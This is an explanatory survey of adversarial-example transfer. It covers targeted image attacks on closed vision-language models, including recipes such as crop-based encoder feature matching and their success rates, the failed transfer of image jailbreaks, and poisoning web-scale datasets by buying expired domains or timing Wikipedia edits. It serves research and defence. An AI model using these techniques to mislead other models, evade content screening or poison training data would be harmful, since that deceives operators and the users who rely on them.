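Suppose cats are labeled y = +1 and dogs y = −1, and a faint texture's score, f(x), averages +0.2 in pictures of cats and −0.2 in pictures of dogs. The average of y · f(x) is 0.2, so the texture helps tell them apart. But if an attacker can shift the score by 0.5, the average can fall to −0.3, and the texture becomes evidence for the wrong animal. Ear shape might average 0.9 and shift by only 0.1, so it would remain a reliable clue. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two features, because both improve accuracy.

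To test whether adversarial changes contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a model on images that all looked mislabelled. They slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image until an existing classifier assigned it to another class they had chosen, then labelled the image with that class. A person looking at the new training set might see a normal cat labelled "dog".

When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, a new model trained only on these images had 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for training on the original data.

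Because the labels are chosen at random, another explanation is possible. An adversarial change can also slightly strengthen a robust feature, and a new model could learn from that slight increase. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label experiment.

A second version of the experiment avoids this problem by using a fixed rule for the labels. For example, every cat might be labeled "dog" and every dog "frog". A model that learned only from the visible shapes would then get ordinary cats and dogs wrong. The trained model still classified 43.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so it must have learned from the faint changes too.

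Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that was accurate and partly resistant to attack. How vulnerable a model is therefore depends on its training data as well as the training method.

Two models trained on similar data would probably learn some of the same fragile features, and an attack on those features would work on both. To test this, researchers made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, relabelled them by a fixed rule, and trained five other architectures on them. Ordinary transfer attacks from ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from these images. Five architectures aren't many, but this pattern is what we would expect if shared fragile features cause transfer.

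### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

Some adversarial examples exploit flaws that only one model has. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made them on purpose. Besides the classifier f under attack, he trained ten more networks f_1 to f_10 for the same task, all of the same design (ResNet-18), and looked for an image x′ that minimises

L(f, x′, y*) + (1/10) · Σ_i L(f_i, x′, y)

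where y is the correct label and y* the wrong one that the attacker wants. The first term makes f give the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other ten networks right.

With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these images fooled f 98.6% of the time but a newly trained ResNet-18 only 0.8% of the time. Images made with ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the two networks 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively. The ten networks used to make the new images were expected to resist them, but the ResNet-18 played no part in the process, so it evidently shares whatever those ten have in common.

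Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these images. The new model's accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% when he used ordinary adversarial examples. It learned the false rule instead of useful patterns and gave 75.9% of test images the shifted label.

He also showed that models can be fragile even when the data have no fragile features. In his example, a network has to tell almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, but 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the training data. Once it had been trained to fit nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image.

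Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They agreed that adversarial examples can come from flaws in a single model, and said they had only meant to show that useful features are one of the causes. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images neither transferred nor taught a new model anything useful, which fits the idea that shared features make attacks transfer. That seems right. Nakkiran's result disproves the claim that all adversarial examples rely on useful features, but it strengthens the case that the transferable ones do.

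### How many directions do models share?

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many independent ways of fooling a model also work on another. They looked for changes at right angles to one another that all raise the loss enough to cause an error. For a linear approximation of the loss, the largest possible number of directions whose cosine with the gradient is at least α is

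1/α², rounded down

and no more than the number of pixels. If a model fails when a change achieves only a fifth of what the steepest direction would achieve, then α = 0.2, and there are 25 such directions.

In tests on two simple networks trained on MNIST, an average of about 44 directions per image fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of these also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the victim 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only about two of these transferred, although random mixtures still fooled the victim 63% of the time. The changes could have a length of up to 5, which is large enough to see in a small digit image.

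They also compared the decision boundaries of a linear classifier, a support vector machine and a neural network. In a given direction from a test image, the boundaries of two models were usually at nearly the same distance, closer to each other than to the image. An attack that goes a little beyond the surrogate's boundary therefore often crosses the victim's as well.

An attacker may not need a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and added it to test images to shift them toward the wrong digit. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a neural network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network was less affected, with 76% accuracy. Part of the models' shared vulnerability therefore comes directly from the difference between the classes.

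To show that models vulnerable to adversarial examples don't always share the same weaknesses, the researchers changed the training data. Adversarial examples normally transferred more than 60% of the time between a linear and a quadratic model trained to tell 3s from 7s. The researchers then changed two pixels in the centre of each image so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can multiply the two values to tell the digits apart perfectly, but a linear model can't use this pattern.

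Both models were still easy to fool after training on these images, but attacks built on one no longer worked on the other. The quadratic model failed when the attacker changed the centre pixels, and the linear model failed when the attacker changed the digit in the usual way. The experiment is artificial, but it is strong evidence because the models no longer had the same weaknesses once the data let them rely on different features.

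### Slightly robust surrogates

If shared features matter, a surrogate should work best when it relies on features that many other models also use. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that light adversarial training produces such a surrogate. They made targeted adversarial examples with ε = 16/255 on ResNet-50 models trained to withstand changes of different sizes. The table gives success rates in percent on four undefended victims. CLIP learns to match images with captions rather than to sort them into classes.

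| Change the surrogate was trained to withstand | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.0 | 43.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Length 0.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Length 1 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Targeted attacks were far more successful when the surrogate model was slightly robust, especially against transformers, but too much robustness made them less effective against ordinary victim models. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust surrogates don't rely on many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, so an attack built on such a surrogate leaves those features unchanged.

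They tested this by altering one photograph until its features in the surrogate matched those of another photograph, then measuring how similar the two photographs' features were in a different network. On VGG-16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with the slightly robust one, and 0.33 with a surrogate trained against changes of length 5. On ViT, the values were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09. Similarity and attack success rates were highest at roughly the same levels of robustness.

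These results also complicate the account by Ilyas and colleagues. Ordinary networks seem to share fewer features than the frequent transfer of untargeted attacks might suggest. Springer and colleagues suggest that such attacks may rely on only a few highly vulnerable features. This would help explain why targeted attacks, which have to move the victim's features in one direction, transfer so much less often. The earlier *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly found that slightly robust surrogates helped untargeted attacks a little and targeted ones a great deal.

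In most newer results, attacks built on robust surrogates transfer more widely. Awad and colleagues found that attacks built on ordinary surrogates worked well mainly against closely related models, such as when the surrogate was a small vision transformer and the target a larger one. Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates depended less on this similarity. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transfer better from robust models to ordinary ones than the other way round. One proposed reason is that robust models respond to a few compact regions of an image that also influence other models' predictions.

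However, greater robustness doesn't always help. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, chose ten surrogates from different parts of the ranking, and tried nine attacks from each on the other defended models. Robustness had no clear relation to transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5, but ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The study also compared only defended models, whereas the largest gain in the table comes from going from no robustness to a little.

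### Do the changes affect people?

People provide an unusual test of the shared-features account because attackers can't use the human visual system's gradient. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made images that fooled several convolutional networks, then showed people the images for less than a tenth of a second (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). The changes to the images shifted people's answers towards the attacker's chosen class.

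In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

The effect on people was a small bias in a forced choice, and they didn't mistake the pictures for cats. This is far weaker than the effect on a neural network, but it suggests that at least some of the patterns in adversarial changes belong to natural images and not only to neural networks.

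### Interference between features

A newer theory traces the cause to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features have to share neurons, so activating one also slightly activates others. This rarely matters on normal images, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their side effects add up in the same place, much like the many small pixel changes in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example.

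In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 neurons. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced both their superposition and their vulnerability. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, images altered by iterated attacks activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as ordinary images did.

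Gorton and Lewis couldn't change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they couldn't show that it causes adversarial examples there. They also didn't test transfer. For superposition to explain transfer, separately trained networks would need similar patterns of interference. That is possible if they learn similar features, but superposition would then add to the shared-features account rather than replace it.

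### Which explanation predicts the failures?

A good explanation has to predict both when attacks will transfer and when they won't. The victim's fragility alone isn't enough, since both models in Tramèr and colleagues' altered digit experiment were easy to fool, but not by the same attacks. Gradient alignment predicts this failure, because one model's gradient was concentrated on the two centre pixels and the other's on the rest of the digit, so the two gradients would have been nearly at right angles.

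Shared features explain why the models differed, which gradient alignment does not. This account also fits Nakkiran's images and the weak transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. It is the better explanation of the cause, but gradient alignment is the better measure when researchers have access to both models. Neither fully explains how the search method affects transfer. For example, *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that studies disagree on whether adversarial examples in flat regions of the loss transfer better, although attacks that search for such regions did well in the 2026 benchmark.

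*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied models that try to recognise AI-generated or manipulated images. It found that transfer depended on whether the surrogate and victim shared a base network, pretraining or training data, and that the most important factor varied between attacks. A low success rate may therefore reflect an unsuitable surrogate rather than a robust victim. The study didn't measure gradients, so it can't show whether gradient alignment explains these differences.

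An attacker who knows less about the victim finds it harder to build a similar surrogate. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) examined this for adversarial examples and targeted poisons in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. They describe attackers by their knowledge of the victim's features, algorithm and training data, and by which features the attackers can change. Limiting this knowledge and control made an existing adversarial-example attack less effective. They designed their own clean-label poisoning attack, StingRay, for such limits, and it worked in four applications.

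All these explanations concern averages over many images. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen model.

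## Do transferred images fool today's closed vision-language models?

Transferred images can make most closed vision-language models describe the wrong picture if the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255. In tests from August 2026, one attack made five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe a picture the attacker chose 56% to 81% of the time. Success rates fall steeply when the changes are smaller. But images meant to make a model abandon its safety training have mostly failed to transfer.

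### Why an open encoder can stand in for a closed model

An attacker can't compute a closed model's gradient but can find surrogates for one part of the model, the image encoder. Most vision-language models use an image encoder to turn the picture into features, which a small connecting network passes to a language model. The language model processes them together with the user's question. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that many such models use a published encoder such as CLIP and may inherit its weaknesses.

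CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, so it gives a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" similar features. Because captions mention objects, actions and settings, these features describe much more than a classifier's single label out of 1,000. The makers of closed models rarely disclose their encoders, but any encoder that supports detailed descriptions must respond to much the same things. If separately trained encoders share features, as classifiers seem to, a change to an image that misleads several open encoders may also mislead a closed one.

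The attacker starts with a photograph x and a picture z that they want the victim model to describe instead. They alter x until an open encoder f gives it nearly the same features as z. Specifically, they look for the image x′ within ε of x that maximises cos(f(x′), f(z)), the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors.

This resembles feature collision, except that the attacker shows the altered image to a trained model instead of adding it to a training set. If the victim's encoder also maps x′ close to z, the language model describes z as it would any other picture. The attack is targeted, so a wrong answer counts as a failure unless it describes z.

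### Random crops and several encoders

The simplest version of this attack hardly worked on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested AttackVLM, which matches whole pictures on a single encoder, in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. It succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they examined why this and two other attacks failed, they found that the changes covered the image almost evenly and contained few recognisable details, and that the victim models often gave vague answers. In 45% to 76% of the failed attacks on Gemini 2.0, depending on the method, the model called the image something like "blurry" or "abstract".

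Their own method, M-Attack, takes 300 small steps. At each step it cuts a random piece out of the altered photograph, covering between 50% and 100% of its area, and enlarges the piece to full size. It does the same with the intended picture, compares the features of the two pieces, and averages the result over three versions of CLIP:

(1/3) · Σ_j cos(f_j(crop(x′)), f_j(crop(z)))

The attack then adjusts every pixel value in the direction that raises this average. A pattern that works only on the whole picture helps little, because the next crop will cut it off or enlarge it. Random resizing helps attacks on classifiers for the same reason. The changes are concentrated near the centre of the photograph, which most crops include, and take on details of the target image.

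Cropping the photograph matters far more than cropping the intended picture. Without any cropping, the altered photographs matched the intended pictures most closely in the surrogates' features but transferred worst. This is the same overfitting to the surrogate that limits iterated attacks on classifiers.

The three encoders also contribute differently because they cut images into patches of different sizes. When Li and colleagues left out the encoder with the largest patches, which preserves overall structure, the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to 3%. Leaving out the encoder with the smallest patches, which captures fine detail, reduced the success rate on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%.

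In the main test, with 100 photographs and ε = 16/255, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It succeeded 78% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the success rate of over 90% in the paper's subtitle holds only for the OpenAI models. The strongest earlier method in the comparison, AnyAttack, reached 42% on GPT-4o, 48% on Gemini 2.0 and 23% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

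Li and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with 1,000 photographs. M-Attack's rate was 87% on GPT-4o. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 19%, slightly below AnyAttack's 21%.

### What the newer attacks add

Later attacks mostly keep the crops and the group of encoders but match more of the features the encoders compute. A vision transformer produces one list of features for the whole picture and one for each patch. M-Attack uses only the whole-picture list. FOA-Attack, a 2025 method by Jia and several of the same colleagues, also uses the patch lists, and their 2026 paper extends it as IAU-FOA.

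IAU-FOA sorts the patches of each picture into ten groups with similar features and represents every group by its average. For each encoder it then minimises

1 − cos(f(x′), f(z)) + 2 · Σ_ij P_ij · (1 − cos(u_i, v_j))

where u_i is the average of group i in the altered photograph and v_j that of group j in the intended picture. The weights P_ij determine which groups the attack tries to make alike. A technique called optimal transport chooses them so that similar groups are paired at the lowest total cost.

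Suppose each picture has only two groups. The photograph's first group has a cosine of 0.8 with the intended picture's first group and 0.1 with its second. The photograph's second group has cosines of 0.2 and 0.6 with those same groups. If distance is one minus the cosine and each pair gets half the weight, pairing first with first and second with second gives a weighted distance of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The opposite pairing gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, so the attack uses the first pairing and tries to bring those groups closer together. FOA-Attack gave every group the same total weight, even a patch of background with no counterpart in the other picture, while IAU-FOA lets badly matched groups count for less.

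The new version also makes five copies of the photograph at every step, with brightness from a quarter to four times the original and random shifts in colour, and averages their gradients. This addition helped the most. On 100 pairs of pictures and six commercial models, the average success rate was 85.5%. It fell to 67.5% without the copies and 69.2% without patch matching.

In the main test, with ε = 16/255 and 1,000 pairs, IAU-FOA succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-5.4, 70% on GPT-5.5, 74% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82% on Claude Opus 4.8. It succeeded 78% of the time on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 79% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The surrogates were DINOv2 (an encoder trained on images alone), InternVL3-1B (a small open vision-language model) and three versions of CLIP.

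Jia and colleagues chose three of the attack's settings by comparing success rates on these same six commercial models. They didn't use the victim's answers to make any individual image, but choosing the settings this way may have raised the rates a little. Their August test avoids this problem because none of its five models were used for tuning. With the same ε and number of pairs, the attack succeeded on 56% to 61% of pairs for three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% for Claude Opus 5 and 81% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

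*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAF-Attack, which uses the same five surrogates but matches features from several of their middle layers as well as the final features. It chooses middle layers whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the final features. The attack starts with a coarse version of the intended picture, reduced to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarged again, and adds detail in two further stages. This keeps the early steps from fitting fine textures that matter only to the surrogates.

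With ε = 16/255 and 1,000 pairs, PRAF-Attack succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-4o, 61% on GPT-5.4, 81% on Gemini 2.5, 70% on Gemini 3.1, 69% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. The middle layers made the largest difference. In a test with 100 pairs, leaving them out reduced the rate on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%.

A third approach is FRA-Attack, which Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They argue that neighbouring patches have similar features, so matching them all mostly repeats what the whole-picture features already contain. The attack uses a cosine transform, similar to the one in JPEG compression, to split the patch features into parts that change slowly or quickly from patch to patch, then matches the strongest of the fast-changing parts.

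FRA-Attack treats the gradient with respect to the pixels the other way round. Yuan and colleagues expect its fast-changing parts to reflect quirks of the surrogate, so they multiply each part by

(1 − d)^p

where d runs from 0 for the slowest variation to 1 for the fastest. The best value of p was 1.5, at which a part halfway up the scale keeps about 35% of its strength.

With three versions of CLIP, ε = 16/255 and 1,000 pairs, FRA-Attack succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5.2, 44.5% on GPT-5.4, 77% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 73% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reached 51% on Gemini 3 Flash and 67% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gradient filter raised the rate on GPT-5.4 from 39% to 44.5%, but the attack worked slightly better on Gemini 3 Flash without it.

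All these attacks depend heavily on having several surrogates, whereas untargeted attacks on classifiers often need only one. With a single CLIP encoder, FRA-Attack's success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini 3 Flash and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6, and M-Attack's fell to 2% or less on all three.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, use a vision-language model's answers to decide where to change the photograph. Their attack, VISTA, covers small areas with grey squares, queries the model about the result, and makes larger changes where the answers shift most or move towards the intended picture. One version queries the victim itself 121 times per photograph, so it isn't strictly a transfer attack. VISTA-Proxy queries the open model Qwen3-VL instead of the victim.

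With eight surrogate encoders, ε = 16/255 and 100 pairs, VISTA-Proxy succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. M-Attack succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 and 81% on Gemini, but only 9% on Claude.

### Which models resist?

The next table compares success rates in percent for ε = 16/255, 1,000 pairs and a similarity threshold of 0.5, which is stricter than the 0.3 used in the main tests of M-Attack and VISTA. Dates are publication dates.

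| Victim model | Date | M-Attack | Best newer attack in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | March 2025 | 61 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | March 2025 | 44 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 6 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2026 | 68 | 93 (PRAF-Attack) |
| Gemini 2.5 | May 2026 | 44 | 81 (PRAF-Attack) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | 49 | 77 (FRA-Attack) |
| GPT-5.4 | October 2026 | 22 | 67 (IAU-FOA) |
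| Gemini 3.5 Flash | October 2026 | 31 | 78 (IAU-FOA) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | October 2026 | 54 | 82 (IAU-FOA) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | October 2026 | – | 56 (IAU-FOA) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 2026 | – | 81 (IAU-FOA) |
| Claude Opus 5 | October 2026 | – | 76 (IAU-FOA) |

Newer models aren't always harder to fool. Claude was by far the most resistant family in 2025, while GPT-4o was the easiest to fool. By 2026 the order had reversed, with M-Attack working on about half of the images for recent Claude Opus models but on less than a quarter for GPT-5.4. The companies haven't disclosed enough about their encoders to explain the change. It could simply mean that newer Claude models have an encoder more like the surrogates.

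M-Attack had been public for over a year when the PRAF-Attack paper appeared, but the attack's high success rate on GPT-4o was still about the same as in the original 1,000-image test.

VISTA's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 conflict with those in other papers. Its paper reports a 9% success rate for M-Attack, whereas the IAU-FOA and FRA-Attack papers both report about 42% on the same model, despite using a stricter threshold that should lower the rate. The PRAF-Attack paper reports 44% for "Claude 4.6". At the stricter threshold, even the version of VISTA that queries the victim model succeeded only 31% of the time on Sonnet 4.6. VISTA's large lead on Claude may therefore be due more to how the older attacks were run for its comparison than to the new method.

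Reasoning before answering gives little protection. FRA-Attack succeeded 74% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning and 77% without it, and its rates on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash changed by less than two percentage points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the encoder's features already describe the wrong picture before reasoning starts, and the language model works from those features however long it reasons.

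Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open model, was the most resistant of the 15 models in the study. FRA-Attack succeeded 28% of the time on it, compared with 57% to 87% on the other five open models. Even 28% may overstate the attack's effect, because four weak attacks that almost never worked on any other model scored 9% to 16% on Gemma. The judge may have rated Gemma's descriptions as similar for reasons unrelated to the attack.

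None of the five papers tested a closed model newer than the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and every closed model came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The rates therefore don't cover the current flagship models. They also come from photographs of only 224 by 224 pixels, much smaller than most that people upload.

### What counts as a success?

It is easy to check whether a classifier gave the attacker's label, but a vision-language model writes a sentence or more, and someone has to decide whether that text fits the intended picture. In all five papers, the victim model describes both the altered photograph and the intended picture. Another language model, usually GPT-4o, then compares the two descriptions without seeing either picture and scores their similarity from 0 to 1.

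In the scoring instructions of the M-Attack and PRAF-Attack papers, a score of 0.3 to 0.5 means the same general theme, 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and 0.8 or higher means the same subject with closely related descriptions. With a threshold of 0.3, an answer can therefore count as a success when it only has a similar theme. The table shows how the success rates, in percent, change under stricter thresholds. All four columns use 1,000 images and ε = 16/255.

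| Similarity threshold | M-Attack on GPT-4o | M-Attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PRAF-Attack on GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87 | 19 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 61 | 6 | 93 | 61 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 3 | 74 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 2 | 54 | 18 |

At a threshold of 0.9, where the descriptions must be nearly identical in meaning, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 6% of the time and PRAF-Attack 21%. PRAF-Attack, the newer of the two, is better at every threshold, but neither often produces a close copy of the intended description.

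The exact wording of the success threshold can also affect results. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 61% at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 but 40% at 0.6, so the judge evidently gave many images a score of about 0.5 and hardly any a score just below it. Jia and colleagues count a score of at least 0.5 as a success, while the papers on PRAF-Attack and FRA-Attack require more than 0.5. If each team applied its rule literally, this choice could explain part of the difference between their results.

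Chance agreement adds very little to the scores at the 0.5 threshold. The photographs were paired at random with the intended pictures, and Chain of Attack, the weakest method in two of the papers, scored 0.2% or less on every closed model.

Keyword matching, a more concrete test, shows that the attack often gets the main object into the victim's description but seldom the whole scene. Li and colleagues labelled each intended picture with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o checked which of them, or words with a similar meaning, appeared in the description. In the 100-image test on GPT-4o, where the similarity judge had counted 95% of the attacks as successes, 82% of the descriptions matched at least one keyword, 54% at least half and 13% all of them. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 31%, 18% and 3%.

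VISTA-Proxy shows the same gap on GPT-5. The judge counted 93% of attempts as successes, but only 35% of the descriptions matched two of the three keywords. M-Attack had a similar success rate from the judge, but 63% of the descriptions matched two keywords. Attacks with nearly equal success rates can therefore differ a good deal in how much of the intended picture they convey.

The lenient threshold of 0.3 agrees with people's judgement. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked three people to decide whether 300 answers from GPT-5, Gemini and Claude matched the intended picture, without telling them the judge's decisions. By majority vote, they accepted 77.7% of the answers, compared with 79.3% for the judge, and the two agreed on 93.7% of them. So this threshold seems reasonable for testing whether a model broadly described the intended picture, but it is too low for testing whether the attacker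 controlled the details.

The number of images also affects how reliable the results are. With 100 pairs, a measured rate of 64% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 73%. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on six commercial models with 100 pairs but 75.0% with 1,000. Two competing attacks also scored about ten points higher in the smaller test, so those 100 pairs were probably easier than average.

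The perturbation bound has an even larger effect. Li and colleagues tested M-Attack at three bounds, with 100 images and the 0.3 threshold:

| Success rate (%) | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 82 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11 | 46 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 5 | 29 |

At ε = 16/255, M-Attack changed pixel values by about 3% of the full range on average, which people can see as faint texture if they look closely. The table suggests that attacks with less visible changes fail much more often, especially on a resistant model.

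There is little newer evidence on small bounds. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report tests at 4/255 and 8/255 for the version of VISTA that queries the victim model. Its rates on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are 26% and 11% at the smaller bound, and 82% and 46% at the larger. These are identical to the rates Li and colleagues had already published for M-Attack on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Different attacks on different models are unlikely to match exactly by coincidence, so the VISTA figures need to be independently replicated before anyone relies on them.

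### Misdescription and safety training

All these success rates measure how often a model misdescribes an altered image. The papers don't test whether such an image can make a closed model comply with a request that its safety training would normally make it refuse, and a high misdescription rate is only weak evidence that it can.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether images that override one model's safety training also work on others. Their images worked on the open models they were made for but had little or no effect on most others. Partial transfer occurred mainly between nearly identical models, such as two training stages of the same model. Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) later reported some transfer to models not used to make the image, in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal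 LLMs*. Their results show that transfer is possible, but the evidence comes from open models and doesn't establish that such images work reliably on closed ones.

The two aims probably differ because they involve different parts of the model. To make the model misdescribe an image, the attacker only has to mislead the encoder, because the language model then describes what the features seem to show. Overriding safety training means changing how the language model responds to a request. That response depends on the language model's own weights and on training that differs between companies, and an open image encoder contains no information about either.

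Also, no ordinary photograph has features that would make every model ignore its safety training, so an attack with that aim may have to exploit peculiarities of one model. A misdescription attack, by contrast, can copy the features of a dog or a cake from a real picture, and encoders trained on similar photographs learn similar features for such objects. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposing that attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if another model arranges its representations in a similar way.

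A wrong description can still cause harm, even if the attack doesn't affect the model's safety training. For example, if a website uses a vision-language model to screen uploads, an attacker only needs the model to describe a forbidden picture as a harmless one. The tests with random pairs of everyday photographs suggest this could work, but they don't measure how often it would succeed against a real screening system, which may combine several models or compare uploads with known images.

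## How could poisoned images get into a real training set, and how many are needed?

An attacker could get poisoned images into a web-scale training set by taking over web addresses that the dataset already lists. In 2023, about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images. The attacker may need far fewer images. In tests with models trained on three million image-caption pairs, three poisoned pairs made the model misclassify one chosen image 40% of the time, and 300 planted a backdoor that worked about half the time. Most backdoor attacks on recent vision-language models have poisoned a much larger share of a much smaller dataset.

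### Lists of links

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could change a training set. Most poisoning studies assume this is possible and measure the resulting damage.

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption, because the images can take hundreds of terabytes to store, and copyright and privacy rules make them hard to pass on. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainers published the list. By then, an address may no longer return the picture that the maintainers saw.

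The weakness is easy to exploit because domain names expire. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and control what later downloads from it contain. Carlini and colleagues found images on expired domains in all ten datasets they studied. Older lists were generally more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, but only 0.71% of those in LAION-400M, from 2021. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or about 200,000 images. Even new lists are exposed, because domains can expire while the images are being collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already for sale for less than $1,000 in total.

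An attack on an old list works only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, the researchers bought several expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. By a cautious count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

The other weakness affects datasets made from snapshots of pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then keeps it permanently. Wikipedia took its snapshots on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could have timed edits to appear in them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, if nobody blocked them for making so many edits. This mainly threatens text datasets, although some image datasets also link to pictures in Wikipedia articles.

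The researchers recommended cryptographic hashes for lists of links. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish hashes of their images, and the researchers gave the most popular download program an option to check them. For Wikipedia, they proposed taking the snapshots in random order or delaying each one long enough to include editors' corrections.

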